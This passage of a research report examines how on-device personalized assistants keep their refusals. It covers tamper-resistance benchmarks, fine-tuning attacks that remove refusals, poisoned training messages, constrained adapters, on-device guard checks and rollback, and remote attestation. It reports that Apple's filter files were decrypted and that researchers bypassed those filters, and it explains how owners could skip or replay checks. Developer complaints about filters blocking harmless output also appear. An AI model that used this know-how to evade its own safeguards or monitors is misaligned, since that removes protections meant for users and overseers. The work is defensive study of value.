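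*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a less encouraging figure. A filtered model with a billion parameters needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The figure rose to 2.1 million when Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model, every 50 steps of pretraining, to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Both figures are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, but the experiments measured different things. Theirs used exam questions about a narrow subject, whereas a model can probably get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, before it has learned many facts. Still, a medical student's notes could easily exceed 100,000 tokens, so an innocent owner who works in a filtered field might restore some of what the developer removed.

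Filters are also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that catches 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removes is unwanted. The paper explores an alternative that channels unwanted knowledge into designated weights, which the developer can later delete. And filtering doesn't always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of safeguards for downloadable models, cites a test in which one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

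### What happened when others ran the attacks

People who invent a defence tend to choose the attacks they test it against. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Comparing examples with steps exaggerates the gap, because one step usually processes a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 4,800. Even thousands of steps, however, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so these defences may still be easy to remove. The 10,000 steps reported for filtering are also the developers' own result, and both papers list Casper and O'Brien as their first two authors.

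Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to replace these scattered tests with one procedure. They exposed 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, to nine threats. Six threats fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one manipulates its internal representations without changing any weights. For every pairing of a model with a fine-tuning threat, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings such as learning rate and number of steps.

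The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They then kept the most harmful result among those where the model's general ability had fallen by no more than 10% of its original score. For example, a model that began with 45% on the ability test could drop no lower than 40.5%. They set this limit because a broken model may comply with every request without giving any useful help.

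Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack. Some small models seemed more resistant, but mostly because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. They refused about as rarely as larger models, which phone makers should consider when testing a small model. Large size did not protect models either, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after a brief LoRA attack.

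TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious tampering, its model still refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. However, even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the ability test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of its answers were marked wrong only because of their format, but regrading them for content raised the score to just 24%.

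Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The seven did not include SEAM. The most similar of them, SDD, also makes harmful training degrade the model, and it ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two safety-trained models. This is a reason to wait for a direct test of SEAM before relying on it.

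### The well-meaning owner

Hardening that a deliberate attacker can defeat might still prevent accidental drift when an owner only wants the model to write better emails. For that to work, several things have to be true, and the evidence for them varies.

First, ordinary training has to do less damage than an attack, and it usually seems to. Two of TamperBench's threats train the model on 1,350 harmless passages from books, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 across these two, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. The 0.35 probably overstates the typical case, because TamperBench searched for the settings that did the most harm. A manufacturer would choose one set of settings for all its phones and could avoid the bad ones.

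On the other hand, book passages contain no arguments with an assistant, while the owner in the example has rejected several silly refusals. Training on those corrections directly affects refusal behaviour, so drift could be worse than in the benchmark, even though the owner means no harm.

Hardening also has to reduce whatever drift remains. The table shows the relevant measurements, all from training without deliberately harmful data.

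| Work | Training data | Measure | Without hardening | With hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Book passages, worst settings found | Harmfulness, 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.26 (CRL) |
| Wang and colleagues | Sensitive but harmless requests, with LoRA | Unsafe requests refused | 90% | 98% (SEAM) |
| Wang and colleagues | General instructions | Harmfulness score | 5.0% | 4.0% (SEAM) |

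CRL, a descendant of circuit breaking, comes closest to this pattern. The average score under malicious attack was 0.85 with or without CRL, but the score after harmless training was 0.09 lower with it. However, this is one comparison on one model, and the difference could be partly luck.

The second row comes closest to an owner correcting silly refusals. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary model and the SEAM model on 2,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. Both models became less likely to refuse harmless requests, as an owner would want. The ordinary model, which had refused every unsafe request in the test before fine-tuning, now complied with a tenth of them, and the SEAM model with a fiftieth. This result would be useful if it held for personal data. But Wang and colleagues invented SEAM themselves, and their experiment used one set of written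 requests that thousands of people might plausibly have sent, which is quite unlike one person's habits.

Circuit breaking failed after training on encyclopedia text that had nothing to do with the suppressed subject, which suggests that the choice of hardening method matters. Even if a defence works well on the unmodified weights, a developer can't infer that it will withstand harmless training.

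The protection must also last, because the overnight assistant trains every night, perhaps for years. At 30 steps a night, it would pass 1,024 steps, the longest run in TamperBench's search, in about five weeks. Filtering has the best evidence of durability, since the encyclopedia training was as long as the attacks. The refusal experiments described above each involved a single stretch of fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so they don't show whether small losses accumulate from night to night or level off.

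Finally, hardening shouldn't do more harm than the drift it prevents. TAR doesn't yet meet this standard, because few people would accept an assistant that lost more than half its score on a test of general ability in exchange for slightly more durable refusals. The losses from SEAM and filtering look acceptable in the published figures.

Hardening that fails against an attacker could still help a well-meaning owner, and it very probably does when the hardening consists of removing knowledge from the pretraining data. For refusals, this benefit is plausible and a few measurements support it, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to rely on. None of these experiments tested personal adapters trained over many nights on real people's messages.

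Poisoned messages from a stranger fall between drift and a full attack, because the stranger controls only a little of the training data. TamperBench includes a roughly equivalent attack, weakened to at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, once its settings had been tuned against this attack, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Hardening offers much less protection against a jealous partner who installs a ready-made adapter, since that person can prepare the adapter elsewhere with as many attempts as it takes. An owner who wants to remove the model's refusals can do the same, or just download another model.

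The manufacturer could measure drift before release. It has the base model and the training code, so it could train a separate adapter on each of 300 volunteers' messages for a few months, then test all the adapters on its own servers, with and without hardening. If none of the 300 lost an important refusal, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of such failures among similar owners. The result would be weak evidence about owners with unusual habits unless the manufacturer also limited what an adapter can express.

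## Limiting personalization to a range tested in advance

A manufacturer that can't see a user's adapter may still be able to decide beforehand which adapters are possible. It could let the phone choose settings only within a fixed range, instead of freely training millions of weights, and test the model across that range before shipping it. It would then have evidence about every owner's assistant without having any owner's data. Some regulators use a similar idea in their rules on changes fixed in advance.

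Nobody seems to have built such a system for safety, but researchers who wanted more efficient or more private personalization have built most of its parts.

### Generating an adapter from examples

The hypernetwork that Augenstein and colleagues propose produces a personal adapter in five steps:

1. The phone joins several of the user's examples into one text. Each example pairs a request with the answer the user wanted, such as a product's details and the review the user wrote.
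2. It runs this text through the base model, with a small fixed adapter attached, and averages the output over all the tokens. The result is an embedding, a single list of numbers that represents the user.
3. For each A or B matrix in the new LoRA, a small network reduces the embedding to 16 coefficients. This narrow point is the bottleneck.
4. The coefficients c₁ to c₁₆ then set the proportions in which the phone mixes 16 learned matrices, roughly A = c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c₁₆M₁₆.
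5. The phone attaches the finished LoRA to the base model and can delete the hypernetwork's extra weights.

Every step is a forward pass, so the phone doesn't need the extra memory that training requires. For a model with one billion parameters, the smallest generated adapter contains 630,272 numbers. The phone can only produce them by mixing matrices that the developer fixed before shipping, so it can't set each number independently.

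The developer learns those matrices from other users' examples. For each user, the developer generates a LoRA from some of the examples, measures how well the adapted model predicts the rest, and adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the error.

Augenstein and colleagues tested the method on three writing tasks, using people who were not in the training data. They compared it with sharing one adapter among all users, putting each user's examples in the prompt, and training an ordinary adapter for each user. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for the one-billion-parameter model with rank-32 adapters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated text shares with what the user wrote.

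| Task | Shared adapter | Examples in prompt | Trained per user | Generated | Users better off than with the shared adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 33.41 | 33.81 | 33.51 | 34.79 | 87% |
| Reddit posts | 26.86 | 26.66 | 26.94 | 28.23 | 83% |
| Titles of research papers | 41.85 | 41.69 | 41.91 | 42.29 | 53% |

Across two models and two adapter sizes, generated adapters had the best average in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that confining adapters to mixtures of fixed matrices doesn't have to make personalization worse. But the gains are small, and the ordinary adapters had only eight examples and two training steps each, so the results don't show that generating adapters works better than training them for longer.

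### A code of eight numbers

At sixteen coefficients per matrix, an adapter with 100 matrices would have 1,600 coefficients, although they can't vary independently because they all come from one embedding. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called LINEUP that fits only eight numbers per user. The private adapters in the paper's comparison have 4.19 million.

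LINEUP has a shared bank of 32 small adapters, called factors. The user's history and the current request together select four factors and set their weights. The eight-number code c then shifts the model's internal activations h at a few middle layers:

h′ = h + Vc

The developer trains the shared matrix V in advance, so the code can only shift a layer's activations along eight fixed directions. LINEUP calculates a starting code from the user's history and refines it with ten training steps. Those steps need a backward pass through part of the model, which the Google method avoids.

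On Llama-2-7B, LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures across six tasks. For tagging films, its accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 61.9% for private adapters. But most of the benefit came from the factors, because accuracy was still 63.4% without the code and fell to 49.7% when the candidate factors were also random. "Eight numbers" therefore understates how much differs between users, since there are 35,960 ways to choose four factors from 32, even before their weights vary.

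### User parts that a company can delete

Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, separate the personal part of a model for a different reason, to make a user's data easy to remove. Their system has a frozen base model and four shared adapters for different subjects. Each user has a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes that holds a preference among the four subjects, vectors that shift the model toward the user's style, and a personal rank-4 LoRA.

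Deleting the folder removes everything personal, because training never changes the shared weights. Schneider and colleagues tested this by comparing word frequencies in the system's output without the folder to those in the unpersonalized model's output. Between 82% and 89% of comparisons passed, and the team attributes the failures to ordinary randomness in the generated text. That explanation is plausible given the design, although the four users were invented profiles.

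Deleting the personal LoRA would give a manufacturer a dependable way to return to a model it has tested. It doesn't limit what the assistant does before the deletion, because the system trains the LoRA without constraints.

### Searching for the worst case

An assistant's only personalized part might be a code of eight numbers, each confined to a fixed interval. If the manufacturer tests ten values of each number, there are 100 million combinations. Testing each combination with 300 prompts would require 30 billion answers, which would take about 950 years at one answer per second.

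However, eight dimensions are few enough to search for the worst case. The manufacturer could score 200 random codes by how often the model complies with requests it should refuse, keep the worst ones, try small variations on them, and repeat. Fifty rounds would test 10,000 codes, which would take about 35 days at the same speed. The manufacturer also has all the shared weights, so it can calculate which change to the eight numbers would weaken refusals fastest. If the model still refuses reliably with the worst code found, that is fairly good evidence that it will do so with every code in the range.

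It isn't proof, since a search can miss a small bad region. Even the full grid could miss bad codes between its points, unless behaviour changes gradually. Suppose the failure rate changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every possible code lies within a distance s of a tested one. Then

worst failure rate ≤ highest tested rate + L × s

but a small and reliable L would be hard to establish for a language model's refusals. Random sampling supports a weaker claim. By the rule of three, if 3,000 random codes all pass, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that bad codes fill less than about 0.1% of the range. Real owners could still cluster in that 0.1%.

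The range also needs limits, and LINEUP's training procedure partly supplies them. Sui and colleagues prove that a fixed number of training steps can move the code only a limited distance, whatever the data. For ten steps with typical optimizer settings, that distance is about 29 times the learning rate, or between 0.03 and 0.23 for the rates they used. The starting code also has a maximum length, because LINEUP calculates it by multiplying a vector of length one by a fixed matrix. A developer could therefore calculate the code's limits before shipping, and a stranger's poisoned messages couldn't push the code past them. If the phone recalculated the starting code every night, small movements wouldn't accumulate.

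If an adapter has 4.19 million freely trained weights and each can take ten values, the number of possible settings is a 1 followed by 4.19 million zeros, which is too many to test. The bigger problem is that the range includes unsafe adapters. Searching it for the least safe one amounts to a fine-tuning attack, and Hossain and colleagues found attacks that worked on all 21 models they tested, so the manufacturer already knows that the worst case is bad. Limiting the range is useful only if it excludes the unsafe adapters.

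For some reward models, a few checks can cover the whole range exactly. *LoRe* (2025) builds each person's reward model by combining a few shared ones, using weights that can't be negative and must add up to one (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*). Each personal score is therefore a weighted average of the shared scores. Suppose each of eight shared reward models scores a particular refusal at least half a point above a particular harmful answer. Every weighted average then does too, so eight checks settle that comparison for all users.

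Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one person can reward what another dislikes. With a single shared direction, this raised accuracy on artificial users with conflicting tastes from 51% to 89%. But when they fitted models to real users the same way, 13 of 1,000 fits were reversed. A reversed model gives higher scores to whatever the shared model scores lower, which could include harmful answers.

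A developer may not need negative weights, because LoRe also reached 89% once it had two shared directions. The developer could include an opposite direction as a separate reward model, and the checks would then show whether that model favours harmful answers. All this applies only to reward scores on the pairs tested. A language model trained on those scores could still behave differently, because its answers are not weighted averages.

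### The missing safety tests

Augenstein et al., Sui et al., and Schneider et al. measured personalization, but none reports a test of refusals or harmful requests. The argument that limiting the range of personal adapters makes them safer is an inference from how these systems work.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) generates adapters from written safety policies instead of a user's examples. With every policy switched on, the share of safe responses from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 80.0% to 97.6%. Switching a policy off generally made the model less safe on that subject, so the same generator can produce safer and less safe adapters. But because each policy is either on or off, eight policies would have only 256 combinations, and a developer could test them all.

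*HyperSafe* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that generates a safety add-on for a fine-tuned model. The add-ons reduced harmful outputs to near zero, including on fine-tuned models that the hypernetwork had not seen in training. A phone might be able to generate an add-on for each new personal adapter, but the reported tests covered models fine-tuned for different domains, not for individual people.

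### Unsafe settings, unusual users and replaced generators

A small range can still contain unsafe settings, because a few numbers can change a model a lot. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning.

Personalization can also change refusals unintentionally. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added directions for traits such as openness to models' activations, which changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. The effect depended largely on how much a direction overlapped with the one the model uses for refusal, and removing the overlap reduced the effect. LINEUP's code also adds directions to activations, so a manufacturer could try removing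 any such overlap from V before searching for the worst case. The possibility of unsafe settings is a good reason to test the range, but not a reason to prefer free training, which can reach far more of them.

Unusual users are harder to plan for. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method would serve someone unlike the training users badly, and they recommend training on real users' data with privacy protections. When they deliberately gave the hypernetwork another person's examples, the score for reviews fell below that of the shared adapter. That test showed only a loss of quality, but a strange enough input might also produce coefficients that no training user had, and therefore an adapter outside the range the developer tested.

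*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that its generator works well for users outside the training distribution. That is encouraging about quality, but good average results are weak evidence about rare inputs. Having the phone clip every coefficient to the tested range would be more reliable. No input could then produce an adapter outside that range, although some unusual owners would get less personalization.

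An owner can also replace the official generator, or skip it and attach an ordinary LoRA trained elsewhere. The manufacturer can make this harder by having the assistant accept only an eight-number code, not adapter files. A jealous partner would then probably have to use a code within the tested range. An owner who controls the phone's software could still remove the restriction, so the manufacturer would need proof that the phone had used the official generator. Remote attestation is meant to provide that proof.

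## Safety checks that run on the user's own hardware

The manufacturer can't run its refusal tests on a personal adapter, but the phone can, because it holds both the adapter and the base model. The manufacturer could ship any of these checks with the assistant:

- a filter on the training data, which drops harmful examples before the phone learns from them (FedDetox, a method for federated learning, does this on each client)
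- a refusal test after each adapter update, with a rollback to the last version that passed
- filters on prompts and answers during the day
- a drift monitor, which measures how far the adapted model's outputs have moved from the base model's

### One night on the charger

Suppose the assistant has three billion parameters and has collected 40 messages and corrections that day. Most of the checks need a guard model, which labels text as safe or harmful. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Meta that takes up 440 megabytes. On an ordinary Android phone, it starts to output its label within 2.5 seconds and writes at least 30 tokens a second. The estimates below assume that the guard model and the assistant each read a text in 2.5 seconds and write 30 tokens a second.

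| Step | What the phone does | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | The guard reads 40 records | Under 2 minutes | 440 MB for the guard |
| Training | Updates the adapter | About 3 minutes | Up to 4.1 GB in total |
| Drift monitor | Compares next-token probabilities on 100 fixed prompts | About 4 minutes | Almost nothing extra |
| Refusal test | Answers 300 prompts, and the guard labels each answer | About 35 minutes | 440 MB for the guard |
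| Rollback, if needed | Restores an earlier adapter file | Seconds | Tens of megabytes of storage per saved version |

The training figures are from the iPhone measurements by Geyko and colleagues. The routine takes about 45 minutes, most of it spent on the refusal test. Each prompt in that test takes seven seconds: 2.5 to process the prompt, two to generate up to 60 tokens, and 2.5 for the guard to process the answer. Lowering the bound on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would take 2,995 prompts and nearly six hours, or longer if the phone slowed down as it warmed up.

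During the day, the guard could add 2.5 seconds before each answer and another 2.5 after it, which owners would notice. Smaller guards may shorten these delays. *GLiGuard*, for example, has 0.3 billion parameters and classifies a text directly instead of writing out a verdict.

### A guard that shares the assistant's weights

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) avoids loading a second model. It freezes the chat model and trains an adapter to recognise harmful text, with a separate output layer that gives a harm score instead of the next word. The phone switches the adapter on to check text and off to generate it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the guard adds nine million parameters, or about 18 megabytes at 16 bits each. This saves memory but not necessarily time, because every check requires a pass through the full chat model.

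The design by Elesedy and colleagues suits personal adapters, though their paper did not consider this use. If the phone detaches the personal adapter before checking a text, the guard uses only weights that the manufacturer has tested. Drift in the assistant then can't change how the guard classifies a given text.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of harmful texts the guard caught, and the second is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged. LoRA-Guard's training data came from BeaverTails, and the other two datasets were new to it. ToxicChat consists of conversations from a public chatbot demo.

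| Guard | Added parameters | BeaverTails | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on a 3-billion-parameter model | 9 million | 82% / 11% | 51% / 47% | 40% / 3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 1 billion | 49% / 3% | 80% / 34% | 25% / 11% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 8 billion | 52% / 3% | 79% / 17% | 21% / 2% |

On the OpenAI data, LoRA-Guard did little better than flagging texts at random. Elesedy and colleagues think this is probably because BeaverTails sets a low bar for calling text unsafe, and they suggest training on other data. A manufacturer could do that, but one person's slang and private jokes will still be missing from any guard's training data.

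The effect of these errors depends on the check. A false alarm in the training-data filter discards one example, but false alarms in the refusal test add up. A guard that wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers would flag about nine of the 300 even if the assistant had refused every request, so the phone can't require zero flags. The manufacturer could instead run the same prompts and guard on the base model, ship the resulting count, and have the phone roll back only when the adapted model's count is clearly higher. Missed failures also weaken the test. Even with no false alarms, a guard that catches 82% of failures raises the 1% bound to about 1.2%, and one that catches half raises it to 2%.

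Nightly training doesn't change the daytime filters. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app makers, compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes line up. If an assistant complies with 1% of harmful requests and the output filter misses 18% of those answers, 0.18% of harmful requests get through. If drift raises the assistant's rate to 10%, the filter still stops the same share of harmful answers as long as it is no worse at recognising the drifted assistant's answers, and 1.8% of harmful requests get through.

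### When to roll back

A phone that tests a new adapter every night will sometimes pass a bad one by luck. If nightly training keeps producing adapters that fail on 1% of requests, each has a 4.9% chance of passing. When the phone draws new prompts for each test, the chance that at least one of these adapters passes within 14 nights is about 50%. The phone would then save that adapter as its last good version, the one it uses for rollback. To guard against this, it could keep retesting the saved version and add up the results.

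Rolling back also discards everything else the phone learned that night. If the owner's corrections of silly refusals caused the failure, training on them again the next night may well cause it again. The phone would have to set those examples aside or balance them with examples of sensible refusals.

Saved versions also expire, because adapters need retraining for each new base model, as Apple (2025) told app makers. After an update, the phone could still use the base model alone.

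### What a drift monitor measures

A drift monitor is much quicker than a refusal test because the model doesn't have to write any answers. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, measured drift on a fixed set of prompts. For each prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to y as the next token, and p(y) the probability after training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

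KL = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the base model starts its reply to the phone-tracking request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If training makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The monitor averages this over all the prompts. It gets p₀ by switching the adapter off, so the phone needs no second copy of the model.

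Paula and colleagues trained three models of about a billion parameters each to classify central bank statements, then to answer school science questions, then to do arithmetic. Each model had one adapter, which carried over from task to task, as the overnight assistant's would from night to night. Google's Gemma 3 drifted most. Its divergence rose from 3.0 after the first task to 3.7 after the second and 8.0 after the third, while its average accuracy across the tasks fell from 52% to 44% to 32%.

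Across all 18 trained versions, those that drifted more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. But the correlation was −0.85 for one order of tasks and only −0.29 for the reverse order, which could easily be chance. The models also differed too much for a common threshold. Qwen 3.5 finished with 59% accuracy at a KL divergence of 3.3, which was more accurate than Gemma at 3.0. Paula and colleagues say that KL divergence needs more validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds for intervention, and they leave automatic rollback to future work.

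They did not measure refusals, and KL can't distinguish a lost refusal from a harmless change of style. An adapter that learned to start every message with "Hey" might score as badly as one that had stopped declining dangerous requests. Measuring KL on prompts the assistant should refuse would make the score more relevant. High drift on those prompts would be a good reason to run a longer refusal test. Nobody has shown that low drift means the refusals are intact, so it would be a poor reason to skip the test.

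### The argument from control of the device

All these checks run on hardware that belongs to someone else. The argument against trusting them goes as follows:

1. A check can run on a device only if it is present there.
2. The owner controls the device.
3. Whoever controls a device can read a check, alter it, skip it or replay an old result.
4. So the manufacturer can trust a report from the device only as far as it trusts the owner's honesty or the hardware's protection.

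A safety check must be on the phone to run there, though its test prompts can be sent later. If the prompts were already on the phone, an owner could train the adapter to refuse exactly those and little else. The manufacturer could prevent this by sending new prompts each night. But the phone still produces the answers, so an owner who had altered its software could have the unmodified base model answer the prompts instead.

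### What happened to Apple's filters

Two of these problems have occurred with Apple's on-device model. Its filters, which Apple calls guardrails, screen everything the model produces and everything it receives, including an app's instructions and tool calls. By 7 July 2025, someone had decrypted and published the filter files, according to Hacker News Highlights' *Extracted Apple Intelligence safety filters, Loss of individuality in society, Bitchat* (2025). RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* (April 2026) reports that security researchers got past both the filters and the model's own safeguards in 76% of 100 tests, before Apple strengthened its protections in iOS and macOS 26.4.

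The published files support the claim that people can read a safety check on hardware they own, even if the manufacturer encrypts it. Apple puts the same language model in iPhones, iPads and Macs, so a secret they share may be only as safe as it is on the least protected device. But people who can read a filter can't necessarily switch it off. As far as RSAC's researchers could tell, users and apps can't access the model's weights directly and have to go through Apple's interface.

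The later attack worked through the text sent to the model and didn't depend on altering or skipping the filters. So a manufacturer could have perfect proof that a phone had run its filters and still not know whether they had worked.

### Locked phones

Owners have more control over some devices than others. A Mac owner can turn off System Integrity Protection, the feature that stops unauthorised code from changing protected parts of the system. An iPhone has no such setting. Most iPhone owners couldn't alter a check built into the operating system, and a jealous partner with five minutes' access to the phone would be even less likely to succeed. The phone could also sign each adapter that passes the refusal test and load only signed adapters.

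A check inside an ordinary app is more exposed to tampering. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes fraudsters who modify a copy of an app, re-sign it under another identity and run it. Even a locked operating system can have flaws that let a skilled attacker take control. In practice, therefore, most phone owners don't control their devices, but some do, and they are the people most likely to want the safeguards removed.

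### What integrity services can report

Platform integrity services help a company's server check whether a request comes from a genuine app on a genuine device. With Apple's App Attest, the app creates a pair of keys, and the private key stays in the phone's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware. The company's server sends a fresh challenge, Apple's servers check data about the device, and the app receives a certificate for the key. The app can then sign each report it sends.

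App Attest protects against replay fairly well. Each signature includes the server's latest challenge and a counter that must keep rising, so a passing result from last week would fail if sent again. The certificate data also help to expose an altered app, because they show which developer signed it and, since iOS 27, which version is running. On Macs, which App Attest supports from macOS 27, the data show whether the owner has turned off system protection.

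Apple acknowledges some of the service's limits. It tells companies to check certificates on their own servers, since a compromised app can't be trusted to check its own. It also warns that a compromised device may pass and then obtain valid certificates for altered apps on other devices. An answer in the Apple forum thread *How can a compromised device pass attestations* adds that those other devices can't sign with a key they didn't create, so the compromised device would presumably have to sign every report for them. Apple offers an approximate count of the keys each device has created for an app in the past 30 days. A high count is suspicious, but reinstalling the app also raises it, and Apple advises against blocking anyone for a high count alone.

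Android has a similar service, the Play Integrity API. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* says it can tell a company whether an app is the unmodified version that Google Play recognises and whether the device is genuine and certified. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* says that every integrity verdict on those devices requires hardware-backed signals. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, an alternative Android-based system, criticises the service as designed for the lowest common denominator and recommends Android's hardware attestation instead, which can also recognise GrapheneOS by its keys. An owner who has replaced the phone's software may have done so for privacy, so a failed check is weak evidence of bad intent.

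Integrity services weaken the claim that whoever holds a device can alter a check unnoticed. If the app and operating system are intact, the manufacturer has decent grounds to believe that the refusal test ran as written. A hardware-signed statement about the training run could give the manufacturer more information.

But it is easier to detect a problem than to act on it. These services mainly protect servers, which can reject a suspicious request. The overnight assistant can answer its owner without a server. If a phone fails the check, the manufacturer could withhold updates or cloud features, but the model and adapter already on the phone would keep working.

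### Most owners aren't attacking their phones

The argument from control holds for reports, but it applies much less to whether local checks prevent harm, because a rollback works even if nobody receives a report of it. If 10,000 phones each have a new adapter that fails on 1% of requests, and 100 of the owners have disabled the refusal test, the test still catches about 9,400 of the bad adapters, assuming the guard makes no mistakes.

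The same is true when a stranger sends poisoned messages, because the phone's software is still intact and working for its owner. The training-data filter might drop the messages, and the refusal test might detect their effect, but a backdoor with a secret trigger would probably pass both.

Even unverified reports have some value when combined. If no more than 1% of phones send false reports, the manufacturer's estimate of the share of phones that fail the test will be wrong by at most one percentage point. That is accurate enough for the manufacturer to notice that a new training recipe has damaged 10% of adapters, but not that it has damaged 0.1%.

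Whether owners leave the checks on will depend partly on how annoying the checks are. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the maker of an app that helps people spend less time on social media complains about Apple's filters. The app uses the model to check whether a user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can offer crisis support, but the filters often block the response. In August 2026, another developer reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the filters had blocked a harmless sporting name. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer asks developers to send in such cases to help the company find gaps in its tests.

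None of these developers wanted harmful output. An owner whose phone kept blocking harmless answers, or kept undoing corrections overnight, would have an equally innocent reason to look for a way to turn the checks off. Some owners may also object to software that scans their private messages, even if nothing leaves the phone. The Apple engineer mentions that app makers may turn the guardrails off in some circumstances, and that the model may still refuse. If the model has a personal adapter, drift might have removed those remaining refusals.

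If the aim is to catch accidental drift, local checks look well worth the 45 minutes they take, though nobody seems to have tested the full routine on real owners' phones. The checks can do little to stop an owner determined to remove the safeguards.

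## Remote attestation of the training procedure

App Attest and Play Integrity give the manufacturer evidence that a phone runs a genuine app on a genuine operating system. They don't show what the phone trained on overnight, which adapter this produced, or how the adapter scored on the refusal test. In principle, hardware in the phone could sign a statement about all three, and the manufacturer could check it without receiving the adapter or any messages.

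Remote attestation usually relies on an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as the Secure Enclave in an iPhone. Even the device's operating system should be unable to read or alter the enclave's contents.

### From a hash to a signed report

Attestation starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A basic exchange between the phone and the manufacturer has five steps:

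1. The manufacturer records the hashes of the software versions it approves. These are the reference values.
2. When the phone loads the software, trusted hardware computes its hash, called the measurement.
3. The manufacturer sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the challenge with a private key that should never leave the chip.
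5. The manufacturer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with its reference values.

The signature prevents forgery, and the challenge prevents replay, as in App Attest. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. It lets the operator of an online AI agent prove to users that a particular safety filter ran. They changed a line of the filter's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

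### Installed software and completed computations

A matching measurement shows that the phone has loaded the approved training program, but not that the program ran. An owner could load it, leave it idle, and copy in an adapter trained on a laptop. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary attestation certifies what is installed but guarantees nothing about what the device then computes.

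Proof of execution prevents the device's owner from attaching a report to an adapter from somewhere else. The verifier asks the device to run a specific function, and trusted hardware monitors the run. The hardware signs a report only if the function finishes without interference. The report covers the challenge and the function's code, input and output, so the hash of a substituted adapter wouldn't match the signed output.

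Training is harder to prove than a single calculation. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, point out that the usual proofs assume a function with no outside input and no memory of earlier runs. Federated training has both, since the server supplies the weights and the device collects its data over days. Their system, SLAPP, accepts stored data only if an earlier proven run produced them, and it never reveals the data to the verifier. The overnight assistant would need a similar check, because each night's training starts from the previous night's adapter.

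An enclave's attestation is also insufficient if the hardware measures the software only when it starts. A bug in a machine-learning library might let an attacker replace the model's weights after the measurement. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called EVOLVE that checks writes to memory while an operation runs and marks the report if anything other than that operation changes the output. On servers, requests took 1.07 times as long with EVOLVE for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The researchers did not test it on language models.

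### What the report must cover

For the overnight assistant, each missing item would give an owner or an intruder a way around the safeguards.

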